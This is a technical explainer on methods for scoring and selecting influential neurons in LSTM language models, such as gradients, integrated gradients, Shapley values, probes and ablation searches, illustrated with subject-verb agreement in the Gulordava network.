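A direct contribution can also include a constant push that has nothing to do with the input. Label affinity, the sensitivity score that Xin and colleagues used for names in news text, removes this constant:

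```
affinity of neuron j to a label = v_j × (average h_j on words with the label

− average h_j on all other words)
```

Here v_j is the neuron's output weight to the label. Computing the affinity requires one run per sentence and a set of labelled words. A neuron that adds 1.0 to a label's score at every word has an affinity of zero. But averaging can obscure a neuron that determines the label in a few difficult cases. Like the direct contribution, the affinity also leaves out a neuron's effects on other neurons.

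Hasani and colleagues ranked neurons without running the whole network. They isolated each LSTM neuron with its own input and recurrent weights, then fed it an input that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, and a sine wave. From the neuron's output they computed five metrics:

- The delta response is the final output minus the initial output when the input jumps.
- The settling time is how long the output takes to come within a 90 percent window of its final value.
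- The amplitude is the difference in output over a cycle of the sine wave.
- The frequency is the one with the most energy in the output.
- The correlation is Σ_t (x_t − average x) × (y_t − average y), where x is the input and y the output.

The delta response and the amplitude are meant to identify strong contributors, while the other metrics describe timing. In a network of 64 neurons that read handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the settling times separated about 20 fast neurons from about 10 slow ones. When the full network read a "6", the fast neurons did react earlier. But the method leaves out too much to measure influence, because the influence of a neuron like 988 also depends on its output weights and on other neurons opening its gates.

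### Gradients instead of removals

A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the margin changes as the neuron's value changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, computes the gradients of all neurons at all time steps in one backward pass, which costs about as much as a few forward runs. Multiplying each gradient by the neuron's value estimates what would happen if we set that value to zero:

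```
value × gradient = h_j × ∂margin/∂h_j
```

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the neuron's value goes to zero. This is exactly true for a second-layer neuron at the last step, because the output layer is linear. The gradient there is the weight difference, so value times gradient equals the direct contribution. Zeroing the neuron gives the same number, and so do integrated gradients and Shapley values (both described below) if they also use zero as the replacement. These scores can disagree only where the signal must still pass through a gate or a tanh.

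In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) tested the shortcut in a deep image classifier without recurrence, comparing several importance scores with the effects of real removals. For each of 100 images, they removed each of the ten filters (groups of neurons that share weights) with the highest importance scores and measured how far the predicted label's score fell. This drop had a correlation of 0.92 with value times gradient and only 0.07 with activation size.

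The 0.92 correlation makes value times gradient look better than it is. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that removing one filter at a time resembles computing a gradient with a large step, so the test favours this score. They also seem to have chosen the ten filters separately for each score. If so, the correlation shows that value times gradient puts its own top ten in a sensible order, but not that those ten are the most influential.

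The same shortcut works for other replacement values. If the new value comes from a second input, as in patching, the estimate is the gradient times the difference between the new and original values. A recent experiment, self-published on a forum, applied this score to Gemma-2-2B, a small transformer. The first prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the second asked for the capital of the state containing San Francisco. The experimenter ranked neurons by the predicted effect of copying their values from the second prompt into the first. Copying the top-ranked neurons in one layer shrank the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" from 6.15 to 0.43. The predicted change was 7.70, about 35 percent more than the actual 5.71.

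According to the post, many neurons with large gradients barely differed between the prompts, many that differed had small gradients, and neither kind transferred the answer. A commenter objected that sorting by gradient should find a few neurons with large effects even if the neurons were random. The experimenter describes the work as exploratory. It took about 20 hours and doesn't show how the score would behave in an LSTM.

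### When a neuron is saturated

Value times gradient can give a badly wrong estimate of a neuron's influence when the slope at the neuron's current value differs from the slope on the way to zero. Suppose a neuron has a cell state of 3, a fully open output gate and an output weight of 1. It contributes tanh(3), or about 0.995, to the output. Tanh is almost flat there, with a slope of 1 − tanh²(3), or about 0.0099, so value times gradient gives 3 × 0.0099, or about 0.03. But setting the cell state to zero would change the output by about 0.995, more than thirty times as much. LSTMs are prone to this problem because a cell state, unlike a hidden value, can grow well beyond 1.

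Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slope over the whole route from a baseline value, here zero, to the actual value:

```
integrated gradient of c = (c − c') × average of ∂output/∂c
                           between the baseline c' and the actual value c
```

In practice, one adds up a limited number of slopes, each multiplied by the width of its slice. With three slices of width 1, the slopes at the midpoints are 0.786 at 0.5, 0.181 at 1.5 and 0.027 at 2.5. The total is 0.994, almost the full 0.995. Measuring the slope at the far end of each slice is less accurate. Even ten equal slices then give only 0.85, because most of the change happens close to zero.

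Value times gradient can also overstate a neuron's influence. In an example adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a neuron feeds a function that stays at zero until its input reaches 1 and then rises one for one with the input. If the neuron's value is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1. Value times gradient therefore assigns the neuron 1.1, eleven times the output, while integrated gradients assign it 0.1, which equals the output.

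The version for hidden neurons that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced is conductance. Instead of changing a neuron directly, it moves the network's input gradually from a baseline to the real input and lets the neuron's value change as a result. For text, the baseline could be a word vector of zeros. With F for the output, y for the neuron's value, and x_i and x'_i for the actual and baseline inputs, the conductance is

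```
conductance of y = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × average of (∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂x_i) along the route
```

This looks expensive, because it needs the effect of every input on every neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs disappears. By the chain rule, it is simply the change in the neuron's value at each step along the route:

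```
conductance of y ≈ Σ_steps ∂F/∂y × (change in y during the step)
```

One forward and one backward pass per step therefore give the scores of all neurons. The conductances in a single hidden layer add up to the difference in output between the real input and the baseline, a property called "completeness".

An older score, internal influence, averages the gradient along the route but doesn't multiply it by the change in the neuron's value. A neuron whose value barely changes can therefore get a high score, and the sign can be wrong. If a neuron falls from 0 to −1 and passes its value straight to the output, the output falls by 1, but the internal influence is +1. In the image classifier, removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the predicted label for only 5 of 100 images. Removing ten or fewer of the filters with the highest conductance was enough to change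 the label for 97 of them.

Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effects of single removals, lower than that of value times gradient. But it outperformed value times gradient when Dhamdhere and colleagues used the scores to choose filters for new classifiers. With five filters, average accuracy over four sets of labels was 68.85 percent for conductance, 56.94 for value times gradient, 48.50 for internal influence and 46.52 for activation size. With 20 filters, conductance's lead over value times gradient shrank to about three points.

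Shrikumar and colleagues found a case where averaging the slope, as conductance does, did not help. In a network for handwritten digits, they took the 10 percent of neurons whose values differed most from those for a blank image and reset them to the blank-image values. They then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the plain gradient times the difference in the neuron's value. DeepLIFT, another method, uses fixed rules to pass the difference between the two runs backwards through the network. Its error was 145.7, and it took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance. But DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how the network is built. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against the plain gradient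 in most cases, because of saturation.

### When either of two neurons is enough

Removal gives the right answer for the saturated neuron but fails when two neurons can replace each other. Suppose neurons A and B are both on, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is on. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

An LSTM gate can easily create this situation. Suppose A and B control a third neuron's forget gate, which has the value σ(−4 + 8A + 8B). The gate is almost exactly 1 with both on, 0.98 with only one on, and 0.02 with neither on. If other neurons also control the gates of the number neurons, this could be why removing neuron 1150 didn't consistently break number agreement.

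Shapley values address this by testing a neuron alongside every possible set of other neurons. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a network with n neurons, the formula is

```
Shapley value of j = Σ_S  |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ m(S and j) − m(S) ]
```

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and m(S) is the margin when the neurons in S keep their values and all others take their replacement values. The weights make j's Shapley value equal to the average amount by which the margin rises when j is switched on, if the neurons are switched on one at a time in random order. In the example, whichever of A and B comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

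The exact calculation is impossible for a real LSTM. The Gulordava network has 1,300 neurons, which form 2^1300 sets, or about 10^391. Sampling 100 random orders instead leaves a typical error of 0.05 in the example with A and B. For the Gulordava network, this sampling takes about 130,000 runs per sentence. Most of these runs put the network into states that never occur on real text, because they replace hundreds of neurons at once.

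Integrated gradients give the same result here with far less computation. A smooth version of "either is enough" is A + B − A × B. Its slope for A is 1 − B, which falls from 1 to 0 as both neurons rise together from 0 to 1, so the average slope is one half. But the two methods don't agree on every function.

The table compares the scores on the saturated neuron, on this pair, and on a pair whose output is A × B, so that both neurons are needed. Each score is for one neuron, while the computation listed is for scoring all 1,300 neurons on one sentence.

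| Score | Network runs | Saturated neuron | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1 forward | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value × gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| Removal one at a time | 1,301 forward | 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, exact | about 10^391 forward | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

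Shapley values and integrated gradients divide credit sensibly, but they can't distinguish two neurons that back each other up from two that are both needed. Removing one neuron at a time can, although the resulting scores add up to 0 for the backups and 2 for the neurons that are both needed, while the output is 1 in both cases. A neuron with a high Shapley value and a removal score near zero probably has a backup.

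### Cell state or hidden value, one word or all

To score a neuron in an LSTM, one must also choose which value to score and at which word. Scoring the hidden value measures what the neuron passes on at that word, and scoring the cell state also measures what it keeps for later.

A neuron's direct contribution and its value times gradient can differ even at the last step. The neuron from the first section that stored the plural of "boys" had a cell state of −0.85, an output gate of 0.9 and a hidden value of −0.62. If its weight difference is −2.0, its direct contribution is 1.24, but value times gradient for its cell state is only 0.80, because tanh is already flattening out at −0.85.

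Adding scores over time can count the same information repeatedly. That neuron held its value from "boys" to "car" with its forget gate at 0.98. At each earlier word, the cell state was slightly larger and its gradient smaller by the same factor, so value times gradient was 0.80 at all four words. The sum is 3.2, more than twice what the neuron contributes to the margin. The sum would be larger still in a longer sentence, although the neuron would be carrying the same information.

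Scoring all the neurons at a single moment avoids counting the same effect twice. The Gulordava network carries everything it has read so far to the next word through the cell states and hidden values of its two layers, 2,600 numbers in total. The integrated gradients of these numbers at one moment add up to the full effect of replacing them. Removing a neuron at every word in a single run also counts each effect once, but it doesn't show when the neuron mattered.

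Gates create a similar problem because they multiply signals. The hidden value is the output gate times tanh of the cell state. Value times gradient credits each factor with the whole product, so together they get twice the credit they should. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule that gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information but are not themselves information. The rule is part of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides its score among the neurons below, usually in proportion to each neuron's value times its weight. This takes one forward and one backward pass.

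This rule may be reasonable for explaining which words mattered, but it ranks neurons poorly. Neuron 1150 helps the network by holding other neurons' gates open or shut, and the rule would give it no credit for that.

### Whether gradients fade for early words

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) found that gradient scores in LSTMs can be almost zero for early time steps, even when the network depends on them. They trained LSTMs to sort artificial sequences into two classes. Each sequence had 100 time steps with 100 random values per step, and only a block of features indicated the class. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to every input value and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the large gradients matched the block.

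With the block between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6 percent of sequences correctly, so it must have used the block, but the overlap was 0.000. With the block in the last 30 steps, accuracy was 100 percent and the overlap was 0.019. The result for the first 30 steps is less informative, because the LSTM was right only 53.4 percent of the time and may not have used the block. Overlaps were low for every network. The highest in these three tests was 0.124, from a modified LSTM with direct connections to earlier inputs.

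Ismail and colleagues explain the fading with a calculation. They argue that a gradient passing back through one time step shrinks by a factor of roughly

```
o_t × (1 − tanh²(c_t)) × f_t
```

For the neuron that stored "boys", this factor is about 0.46 per step, so only 10 percent of the gradient would be left after three steps. But this seems to underestimate the gradient for stored values, because in the LSTM equations a value that stays in the cell is multiplied only by the forget gate at each step. The output gate and tanh apply only once, when the value leaves. With a forget gate of 0.98, 0.98³, or 94 percent, of the gradient is left after three steps. Arras and colleagues similarly note that an LSTM can assign equal credit to the first and last words if the forget gate is at or close to 1.

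How much the gradient fades depends on what the gates have learned. With a forget gate of 0.5, less than 0.1 percent of the gradient is left after ten steps, while with 0.98 about 82 percent is left. If the forget gate has erased most of a stored value, a small gradient correctly reflects that value's small effect on the decision. But the small gradients were misleading in the LSTM with the block in the middle, because its accuracy shows that the early input still mattered. Its candidate values may have been saturated at the block, which would also produce small gradients.

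Ismail and colleagues scored inputs rather than neurons, but the same gradients pass through the neurons at those steps. Ranking neurons by the raw gradient therefore favours those that act late in a sequence. Multiplying the gradient by the cell state corrects for the forget gate, as in the example where the product stayed at 0.80, but not for saturation.

### Following the subject's number through the gates

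A score can also target one piece of information, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) traced this information through the Gulordava network, using the same test sentences as Lakretz and colleagues. To represent a subject with no number, they used the point halfway between the network's vectors for the singular and plural noun, such as "boy" and "boys". They then moved from this point to the real subject in small steps and averaged the gradients of the margin, as in integrated gradients.

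What is new is that they split the result by route. By the chain rule, the gradient from the subject to the margin is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of the slopes along its links:

```
influence of the subject = Σ_paths  average of (slope of link 1 × slope of link 2 × …)
```

The points on a path are the gates, candidate values, cell states and hidden values of each layer at each word. There are 16 paths when the verb directly follows the subject, 6,946 when it follows "the boy near the cars", and 41,561 when an adverb is added after the second noun. The number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between subject and verb, which limits the method to short sentences.

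The same path had the most positive influence in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer through the candidate values, goes through the cell states and hidden values to the second layer's candidate values, stays in the second layer's cell states until the verb is due, and leaves through the hidden values. In sentences without intervening words, it carried 47 percent of the positive influence for singular subjects and 33 percent for plural ones. With a second noun, the shares were 10 and 5 percent, and with an added adverb, 7 and 3 percent. Even the smallest of these shares is large for one path among thousands.

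Lu and colleagues then divided this path among the 650 neurons in the second layer. Neurons 776 and 988 stood out, each with more influence than a randomly chosen neuron in at least 97 percent of comparisons. Lakretz and colleagues had already found both by removing neurons, and De Cao and colleagues had found them with an optimiser, so three quite different methods have identified the same pair.

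The methods give different results for the same neurons. Removal suggested that 776 matters for plural subjects and 988 for singular ones, while Lu and colleagues found that both neurons matter for both kinds of subject. They suspect that the network represents "no number" by a value other than zero, the value used in removal. Suppose 776 has a value of −0.9 for plural subjects, 0 for singular ones and −0.45 for a subject halfway between. Setting it to zero changes nothing in a singular sentence. But moving from the halfway subject to the singular one changes its value by 0.45, so Lu and colleagues' method gives it a substantial score. Both results would then be correct, because the methods compare the sentence with different alternatives.

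Lu and colleagues also conclude that these are the only two important neurons when the verb directly follows the subject. This is harder to accept because Lakretz and colleagues had lowered accuracy on easy sentences by removing ten other neurons together. The two-neuron result covers only the main path, which carries less than half of the positive influence in those sentences. Ten neurons with small individual scores can still matter as a group.

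As a check, Lu and colleagues replaced parts of the network's computation with average values. On sentences with a second noun before the verb, the full network chose the correct verb 87 percent of the time. Averaging out only the subject's main path lowered this to 51 percent, which is close to guessing. Keeping only that path and averaging out the rest gave 70 percent. When they averaged out the corresponding path from the second noun instead, accuracy rose to 93 percent. The subject's path is therefore close to necessary for agreement but not sufficient. The test covers the whole path, so it doesn't show how well the two neurons would work alone.

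A score based on the subject's number can't find every neuron needed for agreement. Neuron 1150 tracks sentence structure. If its value is the same for "boy" and "boys", it will score close to zero, even though the number neurons may depend on it.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

Probes provide a different kind of ranking, based on the information in a neuron. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, recorded the neurons of LSTM translation and language models for each word of a text, and trained a linear classifier to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech. Training minimised

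```
−Σ_i log P(correct label of word i) + λ₁ × Σ|θ| + λ₂ × Σθ²
```

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The first penalty favours a few neurons and the second lets groups of similar neurons share the weight. For a single label, the ranking is just the neurons sorted by the absolute size of their weights. For several labels, an algorithm picks the neurons that make up a small share of the total weight for each label, then raises the share in steps and adds new neurons as they appear. The cost is one run per sentence plus training the classifier.

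One weakness of ranking neurons by their classifier weights is that the weights depend on each neuron's scale. A neuron whose values vary a tenth as much needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the classifier, and the penalties discourage large weights. The classifier may also recognise words instead of reading a property from the network. Choosing each word's most frequent part of speech was right for 91.6 percent of English words, compared with 93.5 percent for the classifier on the translation model.

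A probe can score well by memorising words, so Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, also gave each word a random label and measured how well the probe learned those labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, and it is low for a probe that merely memorises. They tested their neuron rankings on three transformers and on ELMo, a recurrent language model. On ELMo, the full part-of-speech probe had an accuracy of 96.48 percent. When they kept only the top 20 percent of neurons and zeroed the rest, accuracy was 83.01 percent, compared with 30.80 percent for a random 20 percent and 15.56 percent for the bottom 20 percent.

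The gap in accuracy between the top and bottom neurons is partly a result of tuning, because Durrani and colleagues chose the penalties λ₁ and λ₂ with a formula that favors a large gap. They measured the final accuracies on separate text, so the ranking does hold for new words, but a probe tuned in another way might show a smaller gap.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raise two objections to ranking neurons with probes. First, when a ranking is tested with the same probe that produced it, the test can't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. Second, a probe detects information that the neurons carry, whether or not the network uses it.

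To test the first objection, they gave each probe the rankings from other methods, using two multilingual transformers, nine languages and 13 grammatical properties. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one type of probe with a random or reversed ranking could beat another type with its own best ranking. A probe's good accuracy therefore doesn't prove that its ranking is good. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with another method's ranking than with its own.

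For the second objection, they introduced a ranking that needs no probe. It sorts neurons by how much their average values differ between labels:

```
r_j = Σ over pairs of labels of |average h_j for one label − average h_j for the other|
```

This ranking was not the best at helping probes predict a property. But Antverg and Belinkov found that it selected more neurons that the network used than either probe-based ranking did, which they tested by changing the values of the top-ranked neurons inside the network. They conclude that the information neurons carry overlaps with the information the network uses, but is not the same.

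There are two good answers to this objection. First, all three rankings shared more of their top 100 neurons than chance would produce, so a probe is a reasonable way to make a shortlist. In an LSTM, for example, Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron with a probe and then changed the tone of generated reviews by fixing its value. Second, some questions are only about information, such as whether an LSTM stores an opponent's strategy at all.

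Dalvi and colleagues also tested their rankings by removing neurons, but this only partly answers the objection. To check a ranking for a particular property, they zeroed neurons in the classifier's input, which tests the classifier rather than the LSTM. They zeroed neurons in the LSTM itself only to check a ranking for the model as a whole. To produce that second ranking, which needs no labels, they trained several networks on the same task and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, assuming that different networks tend to learn the same important features.

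Antverg and Belinkov's evidence comes from transformers, but the distinction between encoding information and using it matters at least as much in an LSTM. A probe on the cell states could rank an LSTM neuron highly even if its output gate were nearly shut. For neurons that feed the output layer, label affinity is a simple remedy, because it is zero if the output layer doesn't use the neuron. For other neurons, we need a gradient or an intervention to find out whether the network uses their information.

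## How is a ranking turned into a small set of neurons?

The simplest way to turn a ranking of the Gulordava network's 1,300 neurons into a small set is to take the top k. This works best for direct contributions at the last step, where the margin is a plain sum, so removing the k largest supporters lowers it the most. Anywhere else in an LSTM, neurons act through each other's gates, so the k neurons with the highest individual scores may not be the best set.

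### The top two and the best two

Suppose five neurons support a decision, and all the others together contribute −2.0. P and Q together contribute 1.0, but only while both are on, because P holds open the gate that Q's value passes through. R contributes 0.8 by itself. S and T together contribute 2.2 as long as at least one of them is on. The margin is 1.0 + 0.8 + 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.0. Removing either P or Q lowers it by 1.0, removing R lowers it by 0.8, and removing S or T alone changes nothing.

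| Neurons removed | Way of choosing them | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | The two highest scores | 1.0 |
| P and R | The best single neuron, then its best partner | 0.2 |
| S and T | Trying all ten pairs | −0.2 |

The top two neurons, P and Q, are a poor choice because removing Q has no further effect once P is gone. The only pair whose removal flips the decision is the bottom two in the ranking.

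A better score can help, such as Shapley values, which would give S and T 1.1 each and so pick the right pair. But if a third neuron could also stand in for S and T, each of the three would get only 0.73, and R would rank first with 0.8. The top two would then be R and one of the backups. Removing those two would leave a margin of 1.2, while removing P and R would leave 0.2.

Duplicates occur in practice. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained small non-recurrent classifiers on word vectors of 50 numbers each. The 31st number dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, the 26th took over. The classifiers spread their reliance over most of the others only after both were deleted, and performance did not drop. A ranking from the first classifier would have made the 31st number look indispensable, without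 showing that the 26th could replace it.

The evidence that some neurons matter only together is harder to interpret. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) studied GPT-2 models, which are transformers, on sentences such as "The nurse said that". The experimenters gave neurons the values they take when the subject is "man", and measured the relative increase in the ratio of "he" to "she". In GPT-2 small, changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of changing them one at a time added up to 4.0. The paper concludes that neurons reinforce each other.

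Part of this gap comes from measuring effects on a ratio of probabilities. Independent effects add in the margin, so they multiply in the ratio. Single effects that sum to 4.0 could combine to as much as e⁴ − 1, or about 54, without any interaction. The figures are also averages, so a few sentences with very large effects can raise them. Comparing sets by their effect on the margin is therefore safer.

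The same experiments suggest that adding more neurons isn't always better. Changing about 4 percent of GPT-2 small's neurons had the same effect as changing all of them, and many of the others reduced the effect when they were changed too.

### The number of possible sets

Trying every set quickly becomes impractical in the Gulordava network, as the table shows for a single sentence, assuming a thousand runs per second.

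| Neurons in the set | Number of sets | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 844,350 | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 4 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 970 years |

De Cao and colleagues estimate that checking combinations of up to four neurons would take more than 10¹² evaluations. That figure fits the number of ordered choices of four neurons from 1,300, which is 1,300 × 1,299 × 1,298 × 1,297, or 2.8 × 10¹². Order makes no difference to a set, so this counts every set of four 24 times. The search is impractical either way, and it grows if the replacement values must also be chosen. With two candidate values per neuron, there are 16 times as many options for four neurons.

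Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* that choosing the best subset of neurons is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. All the procedures below therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

### Removing neurons from the top and from the bottom

The procedure that requires the least computation is cumulative removal. The experimenter removes the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, and plots performance against the number removed. The experimenter then repeats this from the bottom of the ranking for comparison. If the ranking is good, the first curve falls early and the second stays flat until many neurons have been removed.

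In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues studied LSTM translation networks with two layers of 500 neurons. They ranked the neurons in the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, by how closely each one correlated with a neuron in another trained network. In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the top 50 lowered the BLEU score, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar drop after removing the top 50 neurons in their translation networks, just 2.5 percent of the total, and a drop of 0.5 points after removing the bottom 50.

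To get a set from such a curve, one picks a limit, such as a loss of 10 points, and takes the neurons removed up to that point. Removing this set does enough damage, but a smaller set might too, because the curve only tests the top k neurons for each k. In the example with P to T, the curve would not cross zero until all five neurons were removed.

The curve also depends on whether the removed neurons are replaced with zeros or averages. In feed-forward networks, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that zeros did less damage than averages when the networks were trained with dropout, perhaps because dropout already sets neurons to zero during training. With weight decay, the results were mixed, and averages sometimes did less damage.

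Removing neurons by setting them to zero can even make a good ranking look useless. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments on transformers, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking sometimes did more damage than zeroing neurons from the top. When they shifted the neurons' values instead, changing the top neurons always had the larger effect. In one test on Spanish gender, zeroing the top 50 neurons produced an error rate of 1 percent, while shifting the values of the same 50 produced 49 percent. If changing a set of neurons fails to flip a decision, the problem may therefore be the replacement value rather than the set.

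Bau and colleagues also found that neurons may not be the best unit for a small set. One of their methods ranked directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and erasing five directions lowered the BLEU score by 15 points. But a single direction can involve every neuron in the layer, so a few directions may still involve many neurons.

### Keeping the top neurons and retraining

Another approach keeps the top k neurons instead of removing them. Durrani and colleagues used it to find how many neurons a classifier needs to predict a grammatical property:

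1. Train a classifier on all the neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Rank the neurons by that classifier's weights.
3. Keep the top neurons and train a new classifier on them alone.
4. Add another 1 percent of the neurons and retrain, until the accuracy is within 0.5 points of the original.

The transformers BERT and XLNet have 9,984 neurons each, and about 400 in each (4 percent) were enough to tag parts of speech and simple categories of meaning. The recurrent model ELMo needed a similar number, but it has only 3,072 neurons. The table compares BERT and ELMo on parts of speech and on two tasks that depend more on sentence structure. Its last column applies a looser limit of 2 points.

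| Task | BERT | ELMo | ELMo, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 368 (12%) | 153 (5%) |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 983 (32%) | 614 (20%) |
| Syntactic role | 1,500 (15%) | 1,014 (33%) | 675 (22%) |

The set for parts of speech shrinks by more than half when the limit is relaxed by 1.5 points. The size of a "minimal" set therefore depends partly on the limit the experimenter chooses, and means little unless that limit is also reported.

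Retraining also lets the classifier make up for a poor selection. Dalvi and colleagues compared classifiers with and without retraining on parts of speech in an English translation network, where all the neurons together gave 93.5 percent accuracy. Without retraining, the top 10 percent of neurons gave 69.8 percent and the bottom 10 percent gave 15.8 percent. After retraining, they gave 89.1 and 80.6 percent. The neurons at the bottom of the ranking therefore also carried most of the information, so many other sets may pass this test too. As with the sentiment classifier, the test leaves the LSTM itself unchanged.

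Dalvi and colleagues also cut their rankings without fixing the number of neurons in advance. For each label, they added neurons in order of classifier weight, largest first, until these made up 25 percent of the total weight. This selected only a couple of neurons for names of months and fewer than ten for the end of a sentence, but several dozen for nouns or verbs.

### Adding one neuron at a time

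Greedy search accounts for interactions between neurons, at least in part. It first tests every neuron alone and keeps the best. It then tests each remaining neuron together with the first, keeps the best pair, and continues adding one neuron at a time.

With probes this is slow, because every candidate set needs a newly trained probe. Choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in a layer of BERT means training 768 probes for the first neuron, 767 for the second and so on, or 37,175 in all. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a probe that they train only once. For each label, it stores the average value of every neuron and the covariance of every pair, and treats the values as draws from a multivariate bell curve. To test a subset C, one simply picks out the entries for those neurons:

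```
P(label | h_C) is proportional to P(label) × N(h_C; average_C, covariance_C)
```

Here N is the density of the bell curve. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 of BERT's 768 neurons was enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reaches the same goal with a different probe, whose single set of weights works for any combination of neurons.

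Interventions on an LSTM don't have this problem, because the network stays fixed and each candidate set needs just one run per sentence. Greedy search for five neurons among 1,300 takes 6,490 runs per sentence (1,300 + 1,299 + 1,298 + 1,297 + 1,296), while testing every possible set of five would take about 31 trillion.

But greedy search can get stuck. In the example, it removes P and then R, which leaves a margin of 0.2. Removing any one other neuron then has no effect, because S and T still compensate for the loss of each other.

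Working backwards solves this case. The experimenter starts with all five neurons removed and a margin of −2.0, then restores them one at a time, removing a neuron again if restoring it reverses the flipped decision. P, Q and R can all be restored, but neither S nor T can, so the search ends with the right pair, S and T, in whatever order the neurons are tried.

In other cases the order does matter. In the ten-neuron example, the search starts with all eight supporters removed. Restoring the weakest first leaves only A and B removed, while restoring B first can leave five neurons removed. A ranking is therefore still useful in a backward search, because it determines which neurons to restore first.

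### Learning what to erase

Instead of following a fixed order, a search can learn which removals work. Li and colleagues did this for the words of a text rather than for neurons. Their aim was to find the smallest set of words, D, whose removal changes the label that a classifier gives to the text:

```
minimise |D|   such that   label(text without D) ≠ label(text)
```

The hotel reviews averaged 120 words, which allows about 10³⁶ possible sets of words to remove. A second model, called a policy, goes through the text and decides for each word, with some probability, whether to remove it. During training, the policy receives a reward of 1/|D| if the label changes, where |D| is the number of words removed, and nothing if it doesn't. Changing the label by removing two words therefore gives a reward of 0.5, and removing ten gives 0.1. A further term penalises switching between keeping and removing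 words within a sentence, which favours removing whole phrases over scattered words.

The reward doesn't change smoothly with the policy's probabilities, so the policy can't be trained with ordinary gradients. The training method, REINFORCE, instead samples many selections and raises the probability of those with higher rewards.

The sets of words the policy found were mainly phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service. For a bidirectional LSTM, the policy had to erase more words than for a memory network, and it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. The policy only approximates the smallest set, so a larger set may mean either that the LSTM's decision is more spread out or that the search did worse.

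The same formulation works for neurons if D is a set of neurons. But it would still remove them entirely, and Antverg and Belinkov's results suggest that the value a neuron is changed to can matter as much as which neurons are changed.

### Learning the set and the values together

De Cao and colleagues searched for both at once. Their 2021 method gives each of the 1,300 neurons a mask value m_j and a replacement value b_j, and computes

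```
new h_j = (1 − m_j) × h_j + m_j × b_j
```

Neuron j keeps its own value when m_j = 0 and takes the replacement value when m_j = 1. The mask and replacement values are the same for every sentence, so the method searches for neurons that control the decision in general, not just in one sentence.

The first part of the training loss is the probability of the verb form to which the network originally gave the higher probability, divided by the probability of the other form. This ratio equals e^margin, and it falls below 1 exactly when the decision flips. It gives most weight to the decisions that are hardest to flip. A sentence with a margin of 5 adds about 148 to the loss, while one that has just flipped adds less than 1.

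If this were the whole loss, the search could overwrite all 1,300 neurons. De Cao and colleagues therefore limit the number of neurons with a non-zero mask, known as the L0 norm:

```
minimise   Σ_sentences e^margin   such that   (number of neurons with m_j ≠ 0) ≤ limit
```

In practice, training multiplies any excess over the L0 limit by a factor λ and adds it to the loss, raising λ while the set is too large. Under this limit, unlike a penalty on the sum of the masks, a neuron with a mask of 0.01 counts as much as one with a mask of 1.

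A count has no useful gradient, because it stays the same under small changes and then jumps. The Hard Concrete distribution gets around this by making each mask random during training. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

```
s   = σ( (log u − log(1 − u) + γ_j) / τ )
m_j = min(1, max(0, s × (r − l) + l))
```

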